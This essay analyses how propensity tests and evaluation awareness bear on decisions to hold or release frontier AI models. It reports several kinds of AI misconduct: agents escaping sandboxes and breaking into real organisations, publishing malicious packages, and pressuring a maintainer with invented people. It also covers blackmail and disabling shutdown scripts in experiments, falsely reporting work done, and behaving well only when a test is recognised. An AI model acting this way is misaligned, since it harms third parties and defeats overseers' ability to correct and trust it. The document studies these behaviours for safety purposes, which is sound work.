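The harm from a mistaken release has two parts. The first grows with time and is roughly the harm the model does per day multiplied by the number of days until the developer stops it. The second is the harm that remains afterward. The daily harm can be large because many customers use the same model. A fault in a popular agent can affect thousands of companies in the same week, while a careless employee usually damages only one.

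The Hugging Face incident shows what agents can do outside a test. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure to get round the restrictions that kept them off the internet, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. They set up unauthorised communication channels and entered Hugging Face's systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability in the company's servers.

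All of this happened before release, while the agents were operating under reduced safeguards, so a hold on release would not have prevented it. The incident is evidence of how much damage misbehaving agents can do, but not of how often a released model would do the same.

Noticing such behaviour can take a long time. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Zvi recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI discovered only after the attack that its models had also had access to what amounted to a shared message board for months during training. According to KTVU, Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs before the company established that Claude had broken into three organisations. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. Google disclosed this in September after an inquiry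 by the Wall Street Journal, but the company may have known for some time.

Good monitoring can shorten the delay. OpenAI credits its monitor, a second model that watches the one in training, with catching the September incident. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning activity, and it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also has systems for taking down the models it serves to customers, as Raj (2026) notes in *Stopped in 35 secs*. How long the harm from a hosted model lasts therefore depends mostly on how long it takes to notice the problem.

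But taking down a model does not undo what it has already done. If an agent sends a customer's files to a stranger, the stranger still has them, and nobody can reverse a death. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, cannot even take it down, because anyone can keep a copy and run it. Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this reason for postponing an open model in July 2025.

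### The risk that remains during a hold

A hold can keep a model from the public while the developer's own staff keep using it. According to the Mythos system card, quoted in *joanv's shortform*, internal use began on 24 February, after an alignment review. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a stronger model, "Model 2", which it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was less confident in its assessment of this model's risks than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer captured gains in capability.

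A model used inside the company may have more access than most customers would give it. At OpenAI, this can include the internal network, code repositories, Slack and more of the internet, according to IT之家. OpenAI has also described a model that took misaligned actions during internal deployment. The company redeployed it with a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

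Staff may also use the held model to build its successor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. A developer can therefore offset some of the losses from a hold by using the model internally, but a model that misreports its work could mislead the people training the next one. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for such research, which would postpone this risk only briefly.

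Internal use during a hold raises the threshold for imposing one, because C_FN counts only the harm that the hold would avoid. If internal use leaves a quarter of the harm in place, C_FN in the worked example falls from 19 to 14.25 and the threshold rises from 5% to 6.6%. The developer could restore the full benefit of the hold by stopping internal use as well, but that would increase the loss from a mistaken hold because the developer's staff would lose the model too.

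OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards during development if a model reaches a "Critical" capability level, even if OpenAI has no plans to deploy it.

### Who bears the costs

| | Developer bears | Others bear |
|---|---|---|
| **Mistaken hold** | Lost sales, idle capacity, part of its lead | Delayed benefits, longer use of other models |
| **Mistaken release** | Lost trust, legal claims, stricter regulation | Damaged systems, stolen data, injuries |

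A developer that counts only its own costs will use a different threshold from the one that is best for everyone. Suppose, again with invented shares, that it bears 80% of the cost of a mistaken hold but only 20% of the cost of a mistaken release. In the worked example, it would compare 0.8 with 3.8, and its threshold would be about 17% instead of 5%. At a 10% base rate, a model that fails test B has a 14.3% chance of being unacceptable, so the developer would still release it.

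Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that the returns on its safety investments are unclear, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have told reporters that they fear their leaders will put profits first. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi expects that a leading developer would change a risk threshold if its model crossed it in a seemingly harmless way. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, although a board committee oversees these decisions.

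Sometimes a developer's own interest favours a hold. According to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Altman described the decision to pull GPT-6.1 Astra as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Customers who find that an agent lies about its work can take their money elsewhere. The developer has less commercial reason to protect outsiders whose systems the agent damages, because they were never customers.

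The bias can even favour holding too much. A developer does not bear most of its users' losses during a hold, and *Radical Optionality* points out that AI companies have strong incentives to avoid disasters that would hurt their reputation and provoke regulation. *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) also suggested that withholding Mythos could benefit Anthropic in the long run, and Amodei believes that responsible practices help the company recruit. Still, the pressure to release is probably stronger, because the lost sales are immediate and fall on the developer, while the harm from a release is uncertain and may fall mostly on other people.

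### Does the asymmetry always favour holding?

The argument for holding a model when in doubt is that a developer can end a mistaken hold but cannot fully undo a mistaken release. Waiting also gives people time to prepare. Amodei credits the Mythos hold with letting many companies secure their systems before models with similar skills became widely available. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, similarly argues for using the time before dangerous capabilities spread to build up society's defences. Both are concerned with misuse, whereas developers of a model with bad propensities would mainly use the time to find and correct the fault.

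Companies as large as OpenAI and Anthropic also seem able to survive the commercial damage from a hold. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release for about four months and still raised $81 billion in its stock market debut in November, the largest on record. It already had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A smaller developer with one product and little cash might not recover from a hold of the same length.

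The strongest counterargument is that a lost lead may not be recoverable either. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, defended removing the company's pledge to pause by arguing that the world is no safer if one company stops while the rest race ahead. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts his logic but regrets the result. Rivals do not necessarily slow down together. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* recounts that when OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic had just argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Amodei adds that a company at the frontier has more influence on others' safety practices, so a careful developer that falls behind loses some of that influence.

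Kaplan's argument is much more persuasive for long holds than for short ones, because postponing one release by a few weeks will rarely decide who leads the industry. If a six-week hold costs 1 in the worked example and the cost is proportional to time, an 18-week hold costs 3 and the threshold rises from 5% to 13.6%. It would rise further if a rival overtook the developer during the hold and kept the customers it won. Every developer can also make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all act on it, none will hold a release.

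A mistaken release is far worse than a mistaken hold when the developer is about to publish a model's weights, or when the model is an agent that controls physical equipment. This is a good reason to hold such models even on weak evidence. The difference is much smaller for a hosted chatbot that the developer monitors closely and can switch off within minutes. If that chatbot would also replace a model that misbehaves more often, a mistaken hold could be worse than a mistaken release.

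## False positives from role-play, contrived scenarios and grading errors

In the worked example, test A stops 180 of 900 acceptable models. Such false positives can occur because the scenario reads like fiction, the task has no permitted solution, the instructions are unclear, the model acts as if nothing it does has consequences, or the grader misreads the transcript.

### Scenarios that read like fiction

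Language models learn from text that includes stories about machines that turn on their makers. When a test has a similar plot, a model may continue the story, and misbehaviour that arises this way is a role-play artefact.

The blackmail experiment in Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", the company's term for models deliberately choosing harmful actions, is an obvious candidate for a false positive because its planned shutdown and secret affair seem contrived. According to the researchers' summary, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider they tested showed at least some willingness to choose such actions. The researchers attributed the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion, though they knew of no such case in real deployments.

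The researchers also compared runs by whether Claude Opus 4 stated that the scenario was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the scenario was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. If the model had knowingly been playing a part, it should have blackmailed more often when it said it was being tested. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so other differences between the runs may explain some of the gap. A model can also follow the logic of a story without writing that it is in one.

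Later experiments found the reverse pattern. On 9 September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The assessment also covered simulated versions of those tests, and whenever a model took a severely harmful action in the simulations, it had concluded that its situation was fake in some way.

The two results are compatible if a model's behaviour depends on what kind of test it believes it is in. A model that recognises an ethics test has a reason to behave well, whereas one that recognises a hacking exercise may treat it as permission to attack. Testers therefore can't assume that an artificial scenario always makes a model look worse than it is.

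### Tasks with no permitted solution

Many propensity tests block the permitted route to see what the model does next. The model can still stop and report that it failed, but the test may pressure it to continue.

*PropensityBench* (2025) gives agents simulated dangerous tools and raises the pressure on them in steps, for example by making resources scarce. The researchers consider such pressures common where agents work, and the pressure does not adapt to the model's answers to trick it, as a jailbreak would. On average, the models chose a dangerous tool in about 19% of scenarios without pressure and about 47% with it. Under pressure, rates ranged from about 10% for OpenAI's o3 to 79% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer that based a trigger on the higher average would need to know how often real tasks involve this much pressure. Even the lower average does not estimate the rate in ordinary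 use, because most users never give an agent such tools.

Anthropic ran simulated hacking exercises in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information that it could get only by going outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious software package or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. The figures for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were 31% and 33%. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably higher than a fixed scenario would produce, because an automated auditor tries to draw out misbehaviour. It also does not know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions come up in deployment.

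However, an impossible task does not make every model misbehave. Anthropic also built a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, in which the model again had no honest way to reach the flag. None of the eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face in any run, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat for reward did so in 38% of runs. Even a contrived scenario can therefore separate a badly trained model from the others.

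A more serious flaw in a test is that the model has no way to give up. In one of the real incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke its own target by mistake and tried to end the task eight times. The command failed because of an error in the test software, and the model went on to break into a third party's machine.

An unreleased research model also attacked outsiders after its target went offline. Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point and added an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model gave up within four turns in every replay. If a test records such an attack but gives the model no way to end the task, the result may be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it can stop.

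### Unclear instructions

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, gave models simple tasks and warned them that their machine might shut down before they finished. Some models disabled the shutdown script so they could complete the task, which looked like self-preservation.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* re-examined the same environment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers concluded from the model's reasoning that it resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. The model stopped resisting when they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority.

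The same change did not work for every model. Palisade tried one prompt that ordered the model to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished, and another that also said this took priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often disabled the shutdown script anyway.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. The rate of interference differed greatly between models and also depended on how strong and clear the instruction was. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

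Whether Gemini's result was a false positive depends on the trigger's purpose. If the trigger is meant to detect a drive to survive, the result was probably a false positive, because clearer wording removed the behaviour. But a user whose agent disables its off switch has much the same problem whatever the reason, and the original instruction to allow a shutdown was fairly clear. Real users often give less careful instructions than Palisade did, so a model that behaves well only when instructions are carefully worded may still be unacceptable.

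### Graders that misread transcripts

Large tests produce too many transcripts for people to read, so developers use language models to grade them. Anthropic relied heavily on such graders in its September assessment and could not check all of their output by hand. It is most confident in comparisons between versions of a scenario, because a grader that is too strict will be too strict with both versions. It advises more caution with absolute rates, which a binding trigger with a fixed cut-off depends on.

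Small grading errors can greatly inflate the measured rate of misbehaviour when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model deceives the user in 1 run out of 1,000, and that the grader catches 90% of these cases but also flags 1% of honest runs. The grader will flag about 1.1% of runs, which is eleven times the true rate and enough to trigger a hold set at 1%. About 92% of the flagged runs will be honest.

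A grader that works as intended can also produce false positives when it is used for a different purpose. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which block users from hacking with Claude, flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of three incident transcripts. Many of the flagged turns came before the model had reached the internet, while it was still doing its assigned exercise. If a trigger counted these flags, it would treat authorised work as misbehaviour.

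Grading errors can also hide misbehaviour. Another Anthropic monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in a real attack, because the model's written reasoning described the targets as simulated. When the company removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The paper comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It argues that the ape researchers were too quick to see human traits in the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and had no strong theory to test, and it calls for research on scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

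Experiments like the blackmail scenario are especially open to this criticism. Without a comparison scenario, a transcript in which a model threatens an executive doesn't show which detail led to the threat. The model's eloquent reasoning about its own survival doesn't establish its motive either, since it can write equally eloquent reasoning for a fictional character. Without a theory of when scheming should occur, people can take misbehaviour as evidence of scheming and good behaviour as evidence that the model is hiding it. A binding trigger built on such a test could oblige a company to stop a release on anecdotal evidence.

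Some of the better research that Summerfield and colleagues asked for now exists. The shutdown experiments varied the instructions over many thousands of trials, and Anthropic edits individual details of a transcript to see whether the model acts differently.

A trigger also does not require a theory of the model's motives. An agent that regularly deletes customers' databases to finish its tasks is unacceptable whether or not it is scheming. But the developer still needs to know what causes the behaviour in order to tell whether it will also occur in real use.

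### When the exercise is real

A model that misbehaves because it thinks it is in an exercise can do real damage if it is wrong. Claude's break-ins at three organisations began as exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) explained that the prompts told the three models involved that they had no internet access, but that a configuration error had left a connection open. Only six of the runs the company reviewed led to a break-in, though many of the others may never have had a route to the internet.

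At first Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that their targets were simulated. In September it revised this account and admitted that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, but it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model the outputs from that run one at a time, and they judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. If asked shortly after it chose this plan, it would usually admit that its actions might affect real systems, but it became less likely to admit this as the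 run went on.

The unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, then wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company. When asked follow-up questions, it confirmed this in 89% of its answers but claimed in 75% that it had permission to access the system. When Anthropic asked who had given it permission, the model conceded every time that the attack was not allowed.

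Opus 4.7 therefore did not mistake a real company for a simulated one. Mythos 5 may have, but it ignored evidence it could recognise. A tendency to dismiss such evidence is dangerous in itself for an agent with internet access.

Anthropic thinks the problem may come partly from training, because many of its models' training environments really are simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the setting was simulated. It was right about the setting, but a model that learns to assume a simulation whenever it is unsure will sometimes be wrong.

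Another incident in July is even harder to explain as role-play. AISI was comparing seven models over 122 runs, with internet access deliberately switched on, when Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub. It also invented people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The software developer Simon Willison was not surprised that agents with open internet access and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets.

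That set-up made the attack possible, but it doesn't explain why the model persisted. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found the model continued even after learning that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. All four models faced similar conditions, so the set-up alone cannot explain Mythos 5's higher rate.

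This evidence does not show that Mythos 5 would attack strangers in ordinary use, where nobody tells it to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic considers this unlikely, and its cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents that it disclosed in July. But Mythos 5 was also reckless outside hacking tasks. In simulated software and data tasks that could not be completed within the sandbox, the isolated environment the model was supposed to stay in, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

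### GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks

Tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced contradictory results. OpenAI reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In simulations AISI published on 28 September, Astra carried out more unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (planting malicious code in software that other people install) than earlier OpenAI models. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, the rates were 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

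The newer model looks much better in one set of tests and much worse in the other. Both results can be accurate if the scenarios differ enough. OpenAI has since added to Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, which limits what the 0% can show. AISI's result may overstate the risk, since its targets were simulated and Astra may have attacked them only because it took them for part of an exercise.

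Another published figure for Astra is 60 out of 499 challenges, or 12%. If a challenge counts when at least one run includes an attack, and every challenge has the same number of runs, then at most 12% of runs could include an attack. In that case, the 29.2% figure must come from different tasks, a different version of the model or a different definition of an attack. A trigger set at 20% would fire on the higher figure but not the lower one, so a rule that named only the behaviour and the percentage would not settle whether to hold deployment.

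Neither figure is the attack rate in ordinary use. Suppose, using invented numbers, that customers give Astra ten million tasks and one in 10,000 resembles AISI's scenario. A 29.2% attack rate in those tasks would produce about 290 attacks, or one for every 34,000 tasks overall. If classifiers blocked nine in ten, about 29 would remain. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage each attack does, and one malicious package can reach many companies.

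It is also unknown whether Astra would attack a real project as readily as a simulated one. Mythos 5's attack on GitHub makes it unsafe to assume that Astra wouldn't. But a developer that held Astra's deployment because of AISI's result would be relying on test conditions that most customers never create.

### Checking whether the test caused the misbehaviour

A developer can replay a transcript with one detail changed and see whether the model still misbehaves. Anthropic did this with two of its real incidents. For Mythos 5, the rates below are the share of replays in which it acted outside its sandbox. For Opus 4.7, they are the share in which it accessed or attacked the real company's system.

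| Added to the transcript | Model | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the internet is real | Mythos 5 | about 45% | about 45% |
| Record showing an established company | Opus 4.7 | 69% | 67% |
| Banner forbidding access | Opus 4.7 | 69% | 23% |
| Operator's note forbidding access | Opus 4.7 | 69% | 0% |

If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed the target was simulated, evidence to the contrary should have reduced the attacks. That evidence raised the share of replays in which the model noted that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it continued just as often. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

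Opus 4.7 responded to statements about permission, so it misbehaved in the test partly because it was never told which systems were off limits. A hold based on this result would be easier to justify for customers who give agents vague instructions than for those who set firm limits.

Clearer instructions can also make a model look safer than it is. In replays where Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before a harmful step, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Agents often work for hundreds of turns, so a prompt that removes the misbehaviour in a short test may have little effect by the end of a long task.

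If a model stops misbehaving once it can give up without penalty, the developer has learned that the lack of that option contributed to the misbehavior. The developer still has to find out whether customers' agents will have the option, and whether the model will use it when a user has told it to finish the task no matter what.

People should also read the transcripts, especially those that would trigger a hold. A reader can notice a broken exit command, or simulated emails that sound as if a language model wrote them. In Anthropic's hacking simulations, a review of the flagged runs showed that Mythos 5 sometimes accepted that the computers were real but dismissed the people as bots or actors, which a score for harmful actions would not have revealed.

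A single transcript can mislead even a careful reader. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the research model had stopped its attack by itself after recognising a real company. When Anthropic later replayed the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of replays.

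## False negatives from unrealistic tests and evaluation awareness

In the worked example, test A also passes 30 of the 100 unacceptable models. A bad model can pass because the test leaves out the conditions that provoke its misbehaviour, such as long tasks, real tools or other agents. It can also pass because of evaluation awareness, if it recognises the test and behaves better than it would with a customer. (A test with too few runs can miss rare misbehaviour as well, but more realism would not help with that.)

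### Conditions that tests leave out

According to the AI newsletter Transformer, hundreds of agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. No test of a single agent could have shown this coordination, however often testers repeated the test.

OpenAI now tests contact between agents. In one test, an agent with a browsing task comes across a simulated message board whose posts urge it to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and never followed the instructions. But the company admits that none of its measurements cover contact between agents working for the same user in Codex, although it had noticed this behaviour in internal testing. A clean result on the message-board test therefore doesn't show whether a model will behave this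 way in Codex.

Short tests can also miss misbehavior that longer ones reveal. Developers increasingly look for misalignment with automated audits, in which one language model plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, found ways to make these audits more realistic, which also made them longer and more gradual. In the new audits, Claude Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it had not performed and skipped approval steps, which the shorter audits had given it less opportunity to do. False reports of this kind were part of the reason GPT-6.1 Astra was stopped, so a trigger that relied on short audits could miss one of the faults developers most want to catch.

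Even the wording of a test's instructions can hide a problem. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra's attack rate was 12% when the instructions didn't mention internet access. OpenAI reports that the rate fell to 0.4% (2 of 500) when AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly. A developer that tested only the more explicit wording would have learned little about how the model behaves when customers give vague instructions.

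### The test-deployment gap

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, give a formula for the difference between behaviour in tests and behaviour in real use. If P_T is the rate of a behaviour under test and P_D is its rate in deployment, the test-deployment gap is

ED = P_T − P_D,

where ED stands for "Evaluation Differential". The rate in real use is therefore

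P_D = P_T − ED.

The gap is positive when the test overstates the problem and negative when the test understates it. For example, the invented agent that exceeded its authorisation in 5% of test tasks and 0.2% of real ones has a gap of +4.8 percentage points.

In the paper's example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that it will scheme in at most 10% of real ones. Suppose other evidence puts the gap at −20 points. Then

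P_D = 5% − (−20%) = 25%.

The model passes the test comfortably, then misbehaves at two and a half times the limit. The claim that a rate is at or below a limit τ is false whenever ED is less than P_T − τ. Here P_T − τ is 5% − 10%, or −5 points, so the claim is false if the test understates the misbehaviour rate by more than five points. The −20 points are an assumption made for this example.

How far a test understates a model's real rate of misbehaviour depends on how often the model recognises the test, and in which runs. Suppose the model recognises a share a of the test runs and behaves perfectly in those runs. If recognition is unrelated to how tempting a run is, the real rate is P_T / (1 − a), where P_T is the measured rate. A measured rate of 5% then implies a real rate of 6.25% if the model recognises one run in five, and 25% only if it recognises four in five. But a model may be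 most suspicious of the runs in which it would otherwise misbehave. In the worst case, the real rate is P_T + a, so recognising one run in five is enough to hide 20 percentage points.

Averaging over more runs cannot reveal the gap between how a model behaves in tests and how it behaves in real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical models. Testers run both models in a mixture of settings, half test-like and half realistic, and report a single average rate of misbehavior. One model always misbehaves in the test-like settings and never in the realistic ones, so its gap is 100 points. The other misbehaves half the time in both, so its gap is zero. Both average 50%. A model that behaves perfectly in tests and always misbehaves in real use would also average 50%.

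Evaluators can distinguish these models only by scoring the two kinds of setting separately. Most propensity tests are worse than the one in the proof because they include no realistic setting.

To estimate the gap, testers need to give the model the same task in a realistic setting and score it in the same way. Outside testers may lack the access or budget to do this. Some tasks, such as the blackmail scenario, exist only as tests, so there is no real-world rate to compare with the measured one. Vishwarupe and colleagues class the gap in such cases as undetermined and treat the safety claim as weakened. That is honest, but the developer still has to decide whether to release the model.

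Real use also varies widely, so the estimate may depend on which kind of use the testers imitate. The paper recommends trying several. It applies the framework using published reports of earlier incidents and does not measure a gap.

In the worked example, even a small gap can change the decision. If eight of the 70 unacceptable models that test A flags recognised the test and behaved well, test A's sensitivity would fall to 62%. A model that passed would then have just over a 5% chance of being unacceptable, and the developer should no longer release it. The only change the developer would see is that the test flagged 242 models instead of 250.

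### Evidence that awareness changes behaviour

The best evidence comes from experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested while keeping the test the same. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models not to scheme. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert behaviour became rarer in tests, but the models also became more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test, and decreased when they introduced such reasoning.

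At least part of the improvement therefore came from the models recognizing the tests. The experiments do not show how large the improvement is in real use, because a test that the model does not recognize is still artificial in other ways.

Anthropic researchers instead used steering, which strengthens or weakens a pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this sometimes made the model more likely to take misaligned actions in honeypots, which are scenarios that contain a planted temptation. Steering can disturb a model in other ways, so lower awareness may not explain the whole increase. But the result is consistent with those from OpenAI and Apollo, which used a different method.

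In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers trained a model to add type hints, which label the expected types of values, to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. When they steered the model towards believing that it was in deployment, it added fewer type hints. Steering can therefore reveal some behaviour that a model shows only in deployment, at least when researchers have trained it to behave differently there.

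Other studies have found little or no effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work on 25 models in which only five had a "compliance gap" above 1%, meaning that their willingness to comply with requests depended on the context they thought they were in, and another study in which stated awareness had only a limited effect on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) ran eight experiments on 37 open models and found that a model's ability to detect a test and its tendency to change its behaviour can differ substantially.

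These findings do not contradict the steering experiments, since different models may respond differently. But they mean that a developer cannot discount every clean result by the same amount to account for awareness. The direction of the effect can also vary, because a model may behave worse when it believes nothing in a scenario is real.

### Evidence that models recognise tests

The evidence that models can recognise tests is much stronger. This ability is necessary for this kind of false negative, but it does not prove that one has occurred.

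Models sometimes write that they seem to be in a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. Such statements are easy to count, but a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* presents a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the tool found signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never expressed suspicion. Citing the same work, Vishwarupe and colleagues report that these signs appeared in about 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations whose users had agreed to take part.

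The tool's explanations are interpretations and may be wrong in individual cases, but random errors would not explain why the signs were so much more common in tests. If the real conversations included less coding, that may explain part of the difference. It is also unclear from the published figures whether Claude behaved differently when it was suspicious, because Anthropic did not measure the same behaviour in matching realistic settings.

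*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) provides the most systematic measurements of how well models distinguish evaluations from real use. The study gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked them to classify each one. It scored the answers with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest.

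Li and colleagues treat a model's ability to identify a test when asked as an upper bound on its awareness, because the model may not think about being tested otherwise. This assumes that the model answers honestly. The rate at which a model mentions the test without being asked is a lower bound. The two bounds can be far apart, since models that do not write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time.

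The scores also depend on method. The choice of questions changed a model's AUROC by up to 0.08, more than the gap between many of the models. Which model wrote a real transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed. The ranking therefore deserves little weight. But in each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. If that continues, a test that worked on one generation may miss the same behaviour in the next.

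*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports the general result with internal measurements. In all six models it examined, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to separate test prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7.

A developer can at least check whether its tests stand out from real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentions being in a test during safety evaluations and in deployment traffic. The rates were similar except in a jailbreak test, where the model sometimes pointed out the attempt. A much higher rate in the tests would have suggested that they were unrealistic, but the report acknowledges that a low rate does not show that the model is unaware of being tested.

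### The GPT-6 Astra results

GPT-6 Astra has excellent scores on OpenAI's alignment tests, but it also shows a lot of evaluation awareness. Its best-known score is 0.0% on a test of cheating. OpenAI selected very hard problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and hid a second copy of each answer in a nearby system that the model was not supposed to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of cases. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately.

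According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, thought the fall from a high rate to almost zero looked like "whack-a-mole", in which OpenAI had suppressed particular misbehaviours without fixing the drives behind them. If he is right, the test no longer represents the situations in which Astra would misbehave.

OpenAI says it did not build training environments to target this test, although its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in general. It wrote two other tests after Astra finished training. In one, an automatic reviewer had just refused to let the model take an action. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, which mostly involved low-stakes barriers such as access errors, Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

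These results are some evidence against Greenblatt's explanation, because Astra improved on tests that did not exist during its training. The 19% also suggests that Astra does not simply behave perfectly whenever it is tested. But the results do not rule out awareness as a cause of the lower rates. OpenAI found that, in the cheating test, Astra reasoned a good deal about whether the task was deliberately impossible. The company suggests treating tests that prompt such reasoning much like tests the model saw in training.

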